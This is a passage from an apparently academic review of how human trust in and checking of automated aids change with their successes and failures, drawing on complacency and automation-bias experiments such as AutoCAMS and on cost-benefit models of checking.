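An operator with the first alarm has good reason to check the tanks before shutting anything down, since nearly half its warnings are false, but can safely ignore the tanks while it is silent. An operator with the second alarm should act as soon as it sounds and keep checking the tanks when it doesn't. A single trust rating would not show this difference.

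In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) found the same division in an experiment where 68 people monitored drones using a collision warning system. Participants acted on warnings more often when the system was prone to misses, and depended on the absence of a warning more often when it was prone to false alarms. The paper calls the first behavior "compliance" and the second "reliance", a narrower use of the word than Lee and See's. The researchers made misses and false alarms equally noticeable, and trust fell by similar amounts after both.

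Outside the laboratory, false alarms are usually easier to notice than misses. Anyone who investigates a false alarm will discover the error, but a miss comes to light only if the leak does damage or someone happens to check. If a tenth of misses surface, the operator of the miss-prone alarm learns of about four misses and two false alarms, while the operator of the other alarm, who investigates every warning, learns of 38 errors. The first operator would think the alarm about six times as reliable as the second would, though the two alarms are equally accurate. People may therefore complain about false alarms as much because they notice them more often as because they particularly dislike them.

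The effect of an error on trust also depends on how much work it creates. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a 2025 study of pill-recognition software, pharmacists trusted the AI less after it rejected correctly filled bottles, an error that would require them to inspect the prescription again. One pharmacist minded this less than the AI approving a wrong drug, because the AI was there as a precaution. *Perfection Not Required* (2021), a paper on AI that translates computer code, describes a study by Kocielnik and colleagues of software that detects meeting requests. Users who expected fewer false alarms thought the software was less accurate, and accepted it less, than users who expected fewer misses. This may be because dismissing a wrongly detected meeting takes less effort than searching for a missed one.

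### Do people punish machines more than humans?

One explanation for why failures reduce trust so much is that people expect machines to be perfect, an expectation researchers call the perfect automation schema. People know that humans make mistakes, so a human adviser's error changes their trust little, but a machine's error contradicts the expectation their trust was based on.

Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people who saw an automated system make errors came to distrust it unless they were told why it might err. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named a harsher pattern "algorithm aversion". As Anthis and colleagues summarise it, people stop using relatively simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and penalise the algorithms more than they would a human adviser.

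Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested the comparison with a simulated medical X-ray task. They told participants that the advice they received came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect, then contained errors, then was perfect again. People trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Trust fell after the errors and later recovered, and people were no less forgiving of the AI than of either human.

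The result separates two claims in the perfect automation schema, that people initially trust machines more than humans and that they punish machines more for the same error. The first depends on which human the machine is compared with, so a study that uses a novice will find a different answer from one that uses an expert. If the second were true, the AI should have lost more trust than the novice did as well, but Rieger and colleagues found no such difference. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, now describes the usual pattern as lower trust in AI than in human experts throughout, with the same fall and slow recovery for both.

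Algorithm aversion may still exist in a narrower form. Rieger's participants kept receiving advice after the errors, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues described people who stop using the algorithm, and stopping lets distrust reinforce itself. People might forgive a machine as readily as a human while they have to work with it, but abandon it sooner when they have an alternative.

Some people also seem to fit the schema better than others. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a complacency questionnaire, distinguishes high expectations of automation, which can still allow for an occasional error, from the all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. In the earlier research it reviews, only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost after errors.

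### Apologies, explanations and deserved trust

Designers often try to repair trust by programming a machine to apologise. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, with 30 students and a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks for a small wall. After a successful delivery, the robot's screen showed a happy face and trust averaged 76.5 out of 100, up from 65.3 before the task. After a failed delivery, trust fell to 57.0. The robot then displayed a sad face, played an apology and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6. In a second task, the robot counted bricks and reported the number. Trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 after a failure, then rose to 61.8 after the apology.

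After the apology, participants regained 44% of the lost trust in the first task and 38% in the second. Every participant received the apology, so its contribution to the recovery is unknown. A group that waited and answered the questionnaire again without an apology might also have regained trust.

After the apology in the delivery task, questionnaire ratings of the robot's warmth, such as how friendly and supportive it seemed, returned to the high 70s. Ratings of its competence, which were in the low 50s after the failure, recovered only to the low 60s. Participants seem to have liked the robot again without being convinced that it would bring the brick. An overall score that combines warmth with competence makes the repair of trust look more complete than it was.

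Explanations can also repair trust, depending on what they reveal. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), a virtual human or robot led participants into a hazard during a simulated military mission. The partner's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered if it explained that it had failed to detect the threat, but only its perceived ability recovered if it explained that it had knowingly taken the risk to save time. The results were the same for human and robot partners, which is further evidence against the idea that people penalize machines more harshly.

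Good performance alone may repair trust. In Violette and colleagues' experiment, the robot never apologised, yet after two videos of it succeeding, 95% of participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence. A small gap remained between people who had first seen only a failure and people whose first video included a success. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* describes a similar recovery among 68 people who read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, the third of which was wrong. Trust dropped immediately, then rose quickly at first and more slowly later. It made no difference whether participants saw confidence scores, read an explanation of what the system could do, or gave feedback. There was no comparison group without any of the three, so the correct answers alone may have caused the recovery.

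Rebuilding trust through better performance has the advantage of relying on evidence, but people have to be able to see that evidence. Pareek and colleagues (2024) note that better accuracy often fails to restore trust fully, and that users who know less than the AI about a subject may be unable to tell that it has improved.

Repaired trust is justified only if the machine has become more reliable or the person has learned when to rely on it. Naderi's robot only apologised between the failure and the next rating, so the extra 8.6 points reflected no new evidence that it could deliver a brick. *Perfection Not Required* notes that the explanations in Dzindolet's study also raised trust and reliance even when the system did not warrant it. If people who hear an apology or an excuse also go back to checking less, they lose the caution that the failure taught them while the fault remains. Naderi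 and colleagues asked participants whether they would delegate a similar task again, but did not measure checking.

An explanation of when errors occur is more useful than a general warning that they do. Operators who know that the life-support aid misreads one sensor during power dips can check those diagnoses and accept the others. Being told only that sensors are sometimes unreliable gives them a reason to excuse the aid's errors, but doesn't help them decide which diagnoses to check.

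## How reliable automation reduces checking

A failure happens at a particular moment, so researchers can measure trust just before and just after it. Successes affect trust more gradually. If the positive loop exists, people should check less as correct results accumulate, for example less in the second hour than in the first.

Finding that people rarely check automation does not prove that a feedback loop is the cause. They might check little from the first minute because they are busy, the task is dull, or the instructions encouraged them to check less. The best-known experiments show clearly that people can monitor automation poorly, but provide less clear evidence on whether their monitoring keeps getting worse.

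### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people, using a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first experiment.

The 24 participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level. They were also responsible for four gauges showing temperature and pressure. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from its normal position. Usually the automation detected the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected the pointer within four seconds. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK"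 light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the fault and press a key. If the participant didn't respond within ten seconds, the gauge reset itself.

The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the automation would monitor the gauges. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

For one group, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for half of these people and 9 of every 16 for the other half. For a second group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups therefore had the same number of missed faults to find, on average. The researchers expected the first group to do worse because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view hardens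 if the device always behaves the same way.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, people caught 82% of the faults the automation missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. The difference was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every ten-minute block after that. The group with constant reliability did no better on the other two tasks, so it had not traded worse fault detection for better performance on those tasks.

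A feedback loop could explain why the gap between the groups widened during the experiment, but much of the widening seems to have come from the group with varying reliability, whose detection rate climbed above 80% after the fourth block. Parasuraman and colleagues report that detection in the constant-reliability group "remained at a low level". Both groups had caught most faults when they practised without automation, so constant reliability went with a large drop in monitoring. But that drop apparently came early, with little sign that it deepened over the following hour and a half.

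The level of reliability made no detectable difference either, which is a problem for the 2010 model, because noticing more failures should have led people to check more. People whose automation missed seven faults in every ten minutes monitored it no better than people whose automation missed only two. If they caught about a third of the missed faults, they would have noticed two or three every ten minutes, so they must have seen the automation fail many times over the session. This is weak evidence that reliability has no effect, because the researchers divided 24 people among four schedules and could have detected only a large difference. Participants may also have underestimated the failure rate, since any fault they overlooked disappeared after ten seconds without consequences.

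For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automation to simulate a catastrophic failure, so participants had to find all 16 faults in each block themselves. The group that had experienced constant reliability improved but did not catch up with the other group, so the failure restored only some of its lost monitoring.

### Why a second task matters

In their second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people detected the automation's failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether reliability was constant or varied. People kept checking even reliable automation, which fits the reward that drives learned carelessness, because skipping a check gains them little when they have nothing else to do.

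A heavier workload also makes people more likely to use automation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a computer experiment by Victor Riley in which students sorted characters into letters and numbers while also correcting the position of a drifting marker. They could hand the sorting to automation that was right 50% or 90% of the time. About 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high. The proportion did not fall after the automation failed, and in a follow-up experiment with pilots, a third kept using it throughout the period when it was failing. Riley measured use rather than checking, so some of those pilots may have been watching the automation closely.

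An earlier experiment found that automation affected monitoring much less. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, asked 40 students to watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had a computer aid that displayed an alert when this happened. The aid caught 22 of the 24 cases, missing one about 15 minutes into the session and another near the end.

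Students with the aid noticed 35 of the 40 missed cases (two for each of 20 people), and students without it noticed 36. The aid slowed students most at the beginning, although the researchers had predicted that its effect would be greatest at the end because people would come to depend on it more. Students with the aid took an average of 28 seconds to notice the first missed case, twice as long as the 14 seconds for those without it. For the last missed case, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance.

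The similar detection rates are only weak evidence that the aid did not reduce checking. Two aircraft at the same altitude stayed that way for 90 seconds, so someone who compared all the altitudes once a minute would have caught every case. Detection times are a more sensitive measure, and they suggest that the aid did reduce checking during the first 15 minutes.

The experiment was also a poor test of whether that reduction would grow. Every student with the aid noticed its first miss, so they knew from experience for the rest of the session that it could fail, and the negative loop may have cancelled out the positive one. Students also had to look for a second kind of event, in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. The aid did not help with these, so students had to keep scanning the same part of the screen that it was scanning for them. In the flight simulation, by contrast,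 the other tasks drew people's eyes away from the gauges.

The students without the aid had no automation to become complacent about, but they still took ten seconds longer to notice the last case than the first. Students in both groups also reported feeling much more bored and tired by the end. Monitoring can therefore get worse over two hours without any feedback loop, so an experiment that finds a decline needs a comparison group to show that fatigue did not cause it.

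### Rarer failures and longer experience

The automation in these experiments failed far more often than an autopilot does. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman studied automation that failed only once, and found that people were less likely to notice the failure late in a session than early on. Late in the session, people had seen more correct performance, as the positive loop requires, but they had also been sitting at the screen for longer, so the decline alone doesn't show whether the loop caused it.

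Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, offer better evidence of growth because they followed people across several sessions. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring a display for failures. In the second of two studies, they tested over three sessions whether people could detect a single automation failure. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people became worse at monitoring the highly reliable systems as they gained experience with them, even though practice usually improves performance. Fatigue is also a less convincing explanation because people can rest between sessions, although boredom with a familiar display may carry over.

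Their results also suggest that the level of reliability does matter, at least when it is high. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found something similar in a task where people detected conflicts between aircraft, using an aid whose advice was right either 75% or 95% of the time. Loft fitted people's choices and response times with a model in which evidence for each answer builds up until one answer reaches a threshold and the person responds. People with the 75% aid mostly treated it as an adviser. For people with the 95% aid, the advice itself counted as evidence and pushed them directly towards an answer. How strongly it did so was related to how much they trusted the aid.

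In this model, a controller can check less without looking away. A controller who has already counted the aid's advice as evidence needs less from the radar before responding, and so may look at the right aircraft but stop too soon. When people in Loft's experiment answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than people working without an aid, presumably because they had to overcome the influence of the advice. A record of where they looked might have shown nothing unusual. But Loft compared aids of different reliability, so the comparison concerns how much people depended on each aid, not whether that dependence grew.

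Some people may monitor automation poorly whatever their experience with it. Gawron describes a 2001 experiment in which Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students a questionnaire about their potential for complacency. The half with the higher scores were worse at noticing failures in an automated system over two 40-minute sessions. They were also worse at a manual tracking task, which attitudes to automation do not obviously explain. High scorers tended to be more prone to boredom and to everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. The questionnaire may therefore have identified people who have trouble concentrating on any task, automated or not.

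### When it makes sense not to check

People automate a task partly so that they can pay less attention to it. In another experiment in the 1992 paper, automation took over one of the participant's three flight tasks for ten minutes at a time. While a task was automated, participants noticed between a quarter and a half of the small irregularities the researchers had put into it. They usually did better at the other tasks, at least until practice reduced the benefit. When they took the automated task back, they showed no lasting loss of performance.

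NASA's database of aviation incidents defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". It is hard to decide what counts as unjustified, and Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the monitoring experiments on these grounds. An operator who sensibly checks only occasionally for rare failures will sometimes miss one, so a missed failure does not prove complacency.

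The gauges in the flight simulation illustrate the objection. Each missed fault lasted ten seconds. A person who glanced at the gauges every 12 seconds and recognised any fault at once would catch about 83% of the faults. Someone who did the same every 30 seconds would catch about 33%. These figures are close to the detection rates of the two groups. The researchers inferred monitoring from the faults that people caught, so the real pattern of glances is unknown. But a person who looks at the gauges twice a minute while steering an aircraft and balancing its fuel is not obviously neglecting them.

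Whether operators should check more often depends on how much time and effort a check takes and how much harm a missed failure does. Suppose an aid is wrong in 1% of cases and a check always reveals the error. Operators then need to check 100 cases, on average, to prevent one missed failure. They should check every time if preventing that failure is worth the effort of 500 checks, but if it is worth only 50, they would do better not to check at all.

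More generally, a check is worthwhile when the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss from missing it exceeds the effort of checking. The table gives the average loss from leaving one case unchecked, with the effort of one check set to 1, so checking is worthwhile wherever the figure is above 1.

| | Aid wrong once in 1,000 cases | Once in 100 | Once in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 50 checks | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
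| A miss costs 500 checks | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |

The calculation also depends on who does the checking and who bears the loss from errors. A clerk who approves automated invoices spends their own time on every check, while the employer bears most of the cost of a wrong payment. Suppose a missed error is as bad as the effort of 500 checks for the employer, but only 20 for the clerk. The employer then wants every invoice checked, while the clerk, who expects to lose only 0.2 of a check's effort by skipping one, has no reason to check any. Skipping the checks is efficient by the clerk's standard but complacent by the employer's.

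Researchers can answer Moray and Inagaki by recording how often people check and comparing that with a standard set in advance. The standard can come from a calculation like the one above, or it can require people to open every relevant display, as Reichenbach and colleagues did in AutoCAMS. An operator who falls short of the standard counts as complacent even if nothing goes wrong, while missing a failure despite meeting the standard counts as bad luck.

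The flight simulation had no such standard, but its two groups could be compared because they had the same instructions and the same average number of faults to find. The group whose automation varied in reliability caught far more faults and did no worse at steering or managing fuel. The other group's poor monitoring is therefore hard to defend as a sensible way to make time for more important work, because their steering and fuel management were not measurably better. It may have saved them effort, but the researchers did not measure that.

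### Learning to check less

Checking an aid less over time can be reasonable. Someone who starts using an aid does not know how often it fails, and each correct result is a reason to think that it fails less often than they feared. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating chances from a short record, is a simple model of this. Under this rule, a person who begins with no idea of the failure rate and then sees *n* correct results and no failures should put the chance of a failure next time at 1/(*n* + 2).

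If missing an error is 50 times as bad as doing a check, this person should check every case until they have seen 48 correct results in a row, and then stop. If it is 500 times as bad, they should stop after 498 in a row. In either case, an observer would think they had learned to be careless, though they had only responded to evidence. The positive loop can therefore operate even in people who are not complacent, because correct results reduce their checking too.

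The simulated pilot that Lüdtke and colleagues built dropped its check after only ten repetitions. After ten correct results, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one is wrong at 1 in 12, so dropping the check is justified only if a miss is no worse than the effort of 12 checks. Climbing through an altitude limit during a fuel-pump fault is surely worse than a dozen glances at a display.

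Experimenters could distinguish sensible learning from a careless habit by varying how serious a miss is. People who weigh the evidence should keep checking about ten times as long when a miss is ten times as serious, whereas a habit reinforced by saved effort should form at roughly the same speed regardless. Neither the flight simulation nor the radar experiment varied the seriousness of a miss, so neither can distinguish the two.

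Laplace's rule also assumes that the aid's reliability never changes. But a sensor may wear out, or an update may make a program worse at something it used to do well. Suppose missing one error is as bad as having to do 50 checks. Checking every case is then not worthwhile when the aid is wrong once in 100 cases, but it becomes worthwhile when the aid is wrong once in 20. Someone who has stopped checking will not notice the change unless the failures are obvious without checking.

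*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* reanalyzes a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches using automation whose reliability fell during the task. The analysis estimates how far reliability must fall for people to have an even chance of reporting a failure within a given period of monitoring. This threshold measures what people notice and report, not how often they check, because they could reach the same threshold by checking often or by checking rarely and being lucky.

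Occasional checks can be worth making even when each one takes more effort than it saves, because they can show the operator that the aid has changed. But an operator who checks one case in 20, picked at random, misses about 19 errors for each one found.

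## Experiments that test both loops together

To compare the two loops, researchers need to measure trust and checking in the same people, using automation that sometimes fails. Psychologists in Berlin did this with AutoCAMS, the life-support simulator, and concluded that the negative loop is considerably stronger. That is probably true of a two-hour session, but their experiments are much weaker evidence about months of work.

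### Counting what people check

AutoCAMS suits the question because the experimenters know exactly which displays an operator must check to confirm a diagnosis. Nine faults can occur in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, including a leaking valve, a blocked valve and a defective sensor, and each has its own symptoms. The simplest diagnoses can be confirmed with two displays, and others need three or four. In the hardest cases, the displays leave two possible diagnoses, so the operator must also adjust the system twice and see how it responds.

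Manzey and colleagues calculated what share of the necessary steps each participant completed between the alarm and the repair order, so someone who opened three of four necessary displays scored 75%. They also kept a looser count that included useful but nonessential displays.

Accepting a wrong diagnosis immediately creates more work for the operator. Each repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the broken subsystem by hand. If the repair was the wrong one, the operator has to find the real fault and control the subsystem by hand for at least another minute.

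### Failures during training

In an experiment summarised by Bahner and colleagues, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper first tested whether seeing an aid fail in training makes people check it more afterwards. Some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked at the system no more than the others when no alarm was showing.

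Bahner and colleagues next ran a missed-alarm experiment in which the aid missed two of the ten training faults for half of the participants. All participants then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

The researchers measured how much people relied on the alarm's silence by counting their clicks in the two minutes before each fault. People who had experienced missed alarms in training made 19 clicks a minute, compared with 14 among the rest. When the aid missed the tenth fault, 18% of that group failed to notice before a reading left its permitted range, compared with 80% of the others. The groups were small, so these percentages represent about two of 11 people and eight of 10.

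At the second missed alarm, only three faults later, the untrained group's figure was 22%. They had apparently learned about as much from one missed alarm on the job as the others had from two in training. This is one of the clearest demonstrations of the negative loop, because the change happened within a single session and was in people's behavior, not their ratings of the aid.

The lesson did not extend to diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant displays, and 74% of all participants accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, even though they had all seen the aid miss two alarms by then. Bahner and colleagues regard this separation as desirable, since people should be able to trust one function and doubt another. But it is only desirable if the function people doubt is the one that fails next, and in this experiment the next failure was a wrong diagnosis.

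Over the first nine faults, people who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant displays, compared with 49% among those who accepted it. The link between checking and catching errors was weaker for alarms. People who caught the first missed alarm had not clicked measurably more beforehand than those who overlooked it.

### One early failure and 20 successes

The main test of both loops is an experiment with 88 engineering students. Reichenbach and colleagues published it in 2010, and Manzey and colleagues reported the same data in 2012 as the second of two experiments. The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test on another day before taking part. The experimenters told them that the automated aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis it made.

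The researchers divided the students into four groups of 22. Two groups worked for half an hour and received five correct diagnoses, while the other two worked for two hours and received 20. In each pair, one group also received a wrong diagnosis for the first fault. Every session ended with a wrong diagnosis. The researchers had told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks, so none of them knew that their session was about to end.

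The table gives the number of students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

The researchers followed trust and checking over time in the two groups that worked for two hours. They hid a ten-point trust rating among 17 other questions so that students would not guess its importance. Without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then dropped after the final failure to slightly below where it had started. With an early failure, trust fell sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It then climbed slowly and fell again after the second failure, but by less than after the first.

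Students who had seen an early failure completed 97.4% of the necessary checking steps when the aid was right, compared with 92.0% among those who had not. If a fault needs three steps on average, the first group skipped one or two of the 60 steps in a session and the second group skipped about five. This gap in checking did not close as trust recovered.

### The 20-to-1 estimate

Manzey and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses made up for the trust lost through one early failure. The estimate is rough because no student rated the aid right after the 20th correct diagnosis. Students rated their trust only before each block and at the end of the session, so the last rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses, and the next came after 20 correct diagnoses and the second failure.

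The estimate also seems to conflict with the paper's statement that trust in the early-failure group never reached the other group's level. Both can be true if "made up for" means a return to the starting level. For example, two students might begin with a rating of 7. One sees only correct diagnoses and rises to 8, while the other drops to 5 after a failure and climbs back to 7. The second student has regained the lost trust, but not the extra trust that the first gained from the same successes. Reaching the first student's level would take more than 20 successes, and the session was too short to show how many more.

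In the picture-memory task that Yang and colleagues used, one failure cancelled only about three successes. The tasks differ in several ways that could explain the gap. The AutoCAMS students had heard that their aid was highly reliable, and its first failure came before it had done anything useful in the session and left them with extra work. The memory aid failed at least four times in 40 trials, and a wrong answer had hardly any consequences. Neither ratio applies to automation in general.

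### Where the positive loop is missing

The positive loop requires trust to rise with correct diagnoses and checking to fall as trust rises. Trust did rise, but students who had seen no failure checked about as thoroughly in the fourth block as in the first. More correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors either. Among students without an early failure, six accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and three after 20. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the theory predicts the opposite. Bahner and colleagues had also found no decline in checking over their first nine faults.

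The first experiment in the 2012 paper comes closer to showing a decline. Forty-two students worked with one of three versions of the aid and saw 18 correct diagnoses over two hours. They opened fewer and fewer of the displays that were useful but not essential, while their score for the necessary steps stayed around 93.5%. Manzey and colleagues think the students became more efficient by learning which displays mattered and dropping the rest.

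That interpretation fits the data, but a harmful positive loop might begin in the same way. A person who is becoming careless would presumably give up the least valuable checks first. Two hours may have been too short to see whether participants would eventually skip necessary checks too.

Students also skipped more steps when checking took more work, as the theory of learned carelessness would predict. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, the group whose aid carried out the whole repair completed fewer steps than the other two groups. Most of its members opened the displays but tended to skip the adjustments that would have settled the diagnosis. However, there was no sign that students skipped more steps over time.

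A later AutoCAMS experiment did find a decline in checking, though only in some people. It tested 32 students in two sessions a week apart, one by day and one at night after more than 20 hours awake. The aid made its only wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session, after 36 correct ones. Of the 16 students who had that session by day, seven accepted the wrong diagnosis. Those seven had completed an average of 75.5% of the necessary checks, falling over the session to 61.5% at the final fault. The nine who caught the error averaged 94.9% and completed every necessary check at the final fault.

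The positive loop may therefore affect a minority strongly and the rest hardly at all, so an average over the whole group would hide it. But the researchers sorted these students by whether they made the error, and a student who happened to check carelessly at the final fault was more likely to make it, so some of the decline comes from that sorting. Surprisingly, only one of 16 sleepless students in the night session accepted the wrong diagnosis. They checked more than they did by day, perhaps because they knew they were tired.

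The design of all these experiments favours the negative loop. A failure has its effect at once, whereas careless habits may take months to form, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a few hours in a laboratory can only imitate that process. Their students had also just been warned to check everything, and faults arrived about every six minutes. An operator who sees one alarm a week, years after training, has much more opportunity to become careless.

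### How much the early failure explains

The difference in errors, nine against two, is based on very few people. Manzey and colleagues found it statistically significant with a chi-squared test. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, the probability of a difference at least this large is about 5% if the early failure had no effect.

Most of the difference also comes from the short sessions, where six students who had not seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis and none who had seen one did. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students without an early failure and two with one accepted it. This pattern is consistent with the protection from an early failure wearing off, but one or two students acting differently would have changed it. The evidence for a lasting effect on behaviour therefore comes from the gap in checking, 97.4% against 92.0%, rather than the gap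 in errors.

The failure also came at the first fault of the session, before the students had settled into any routine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape their later behaviour. The students may have kept checking because they formed a thorough routine in the first few minutes, not because they were still thinking about the failure. If so, a failure after a year without problems might have a much weaker effect on checking. The experiment could not test this because the simulation stopped as soon as the students had responded to the final diagnosis.

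### Looking but not seeing

A more serious weakness of the checking score is that people can complete every necessary check and still accept a wrong diagnosis. In the first experiment of the 2012 paper, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted its one wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of 14 students working without an aid diagnosed it correctly. Yet 11 of the 18 had completed every necessary check, so the evidence against the aid's diagnosis had been on their screens.

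Students who caught the aid's error spent longer on the displays than they had when the aid was right, while students who accepted the error took no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who accepted it had looked at the readings without taking them in, and called this "looking-but-not-seeing". The timing alone cannot prove this, since people may linger because they have already noticed that something is wrong.

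In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked what the displays had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped necessary checks. Four had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The last student remembered the contradictory readings but still accepted the diagnosis and could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

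Results from four people are weak evidence for a new kind of error. They may also have read the nitrogen flow correctly and then misremembered it because they had just accepted a diagnosis that implied a normal reading.

If success makes people read less attentively while they keep clicking, the positive loop could be at work even though the checking score never falls, which would make the two loops harder to compare. The first experiment provides no direct support for this idea. While the aid was still right, the students who would later accept its error spent as long on each display as those who would catch it, and their clicks could not have identified them in advance either.

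Checking also fails when the evidence is less clear than a gas reading. *EduPanel* (2026) studied an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of the ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught only 55% of the errors even when the rating was four points off. Their task was to judge the AI's output, so a failure to check, in the usual sense, cannot explain the errors they missed. Some errors may have looked like reasonable differences of opinion, which never happens with an AutoCAMS display.

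### Deliberate failures as training

Bahner and colleagues and Manzey and colleagues both recommend that trainers let operators experience failures instead of only warning them. In every AutoCAMS experiment, the people without this experience had heard a warning, but many still accepted the first wrong diagnosis or overlooked the first missed alarm.

A later experiment tested 45 people a week after training them. During three and a half hours of training on a simulated process-control system, participants worked with automation that either was fully reliable, misdiagnosed faults or missed them. In the three-hour test, everyone encountered both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept the wrong diagnosis, which agrees with Bahner and colleagues' findings. The groups differed in trust after training, but these differences disappeared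 during the test.

A training programme would therefore have to include every important kind of failure, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. That is feasible for a diagnostic aid with two functions, but much harder for a general-purpose AI assistant, which can fail in ways that nobody has listed. For example, training people to expect invented sources in a legal brief may do little to make them check the brief's arithmetic.

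Trainers also have to decide how often the automation should fail. Bahner and colleagues had it miss two faults in ten, which gave everyone in that group a memorable experience within an hour. An operator who expected the same rate from a system that misses one fault in a thousand would expect far too many failures and might stop using it. The AutoCAMS experiments could not reveal this problem, because a diagnosis appeared whenever the aid detected a fault and nobody could permanently stop using the aid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. Trainers who stage failures should probably also tell trainees how rare failures are in normal use.

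Finally, trainees have to find out that a failure has occurred. To ensure this, Bahner and colleagues had participants write down every fault they found and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit. The red light also showed participants when a diagnosis was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which people answered questions with help from an AI adviser. Participants adjusted their reliance to the quality of its advice only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on every previous question was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

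## Mathematical models of trust and reliance over time

Laboratory sessions last for hours, but the question is which loop dominates over months of use. Mathematical models are one way to estimate this. A model specifies how much each success or failure of the automation changes trust, and how trust changes what the operator does next. Researchers can then calculate the effect of thousands of such events. The results depend on the model's rules, which researchers have tested almost entirely on data from laboratory sessions.

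### How small differences grow

In Lee and See's closed loop, people who distrust automation seldom use it and so see little that could change their minds. The same loop can turn small differences in trust into large ones.

Suppose two operators trust an automatic pump controller almost equally, but only one trusts it enough to switch it on. That operator watches it work and comes to trust it more. The other runs the pump by hand and sees nothing that would raise their trust, so it stays low or may decline. Eventually one operator always uses the controller and the other never does, and a visitor might wrongly assume that the second had seen it fail.

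Lee and See think this process may explain why people's trust in the same automation varies so widely, and why operators often settle on fully automatic or fully manual control. The problem is worse when trust lags behind performance. If trust reflects how the automation performed last week, operators keep using it after it has deteriorated and keep avoiding it after someone has repaired it.

Lee and See's loop has no numbers in it, so it cannot show how small a difference would separate the two operators or how long that would take.

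### Gao and Lee's equations

Gao and Lee (2006) model the feedback loop quantitatively in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. They adapt decision field theory, in which a person's preference builds up until it crosses a threshold and the person makes a choice. In their model, an operator repeatedly chooses between automatic and manual control, and time advances in steps, numbered *n*.

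The operator starts with a belief about what the automation can do, *B*. While the operator can observe the automation, this belief moves towards the automation's true capability, *C*:

*B*(*n*) = *B*(*n* − 1) + (1/*b*₁) × (*C*(*n* − 1) − *B*(*n* − 1))

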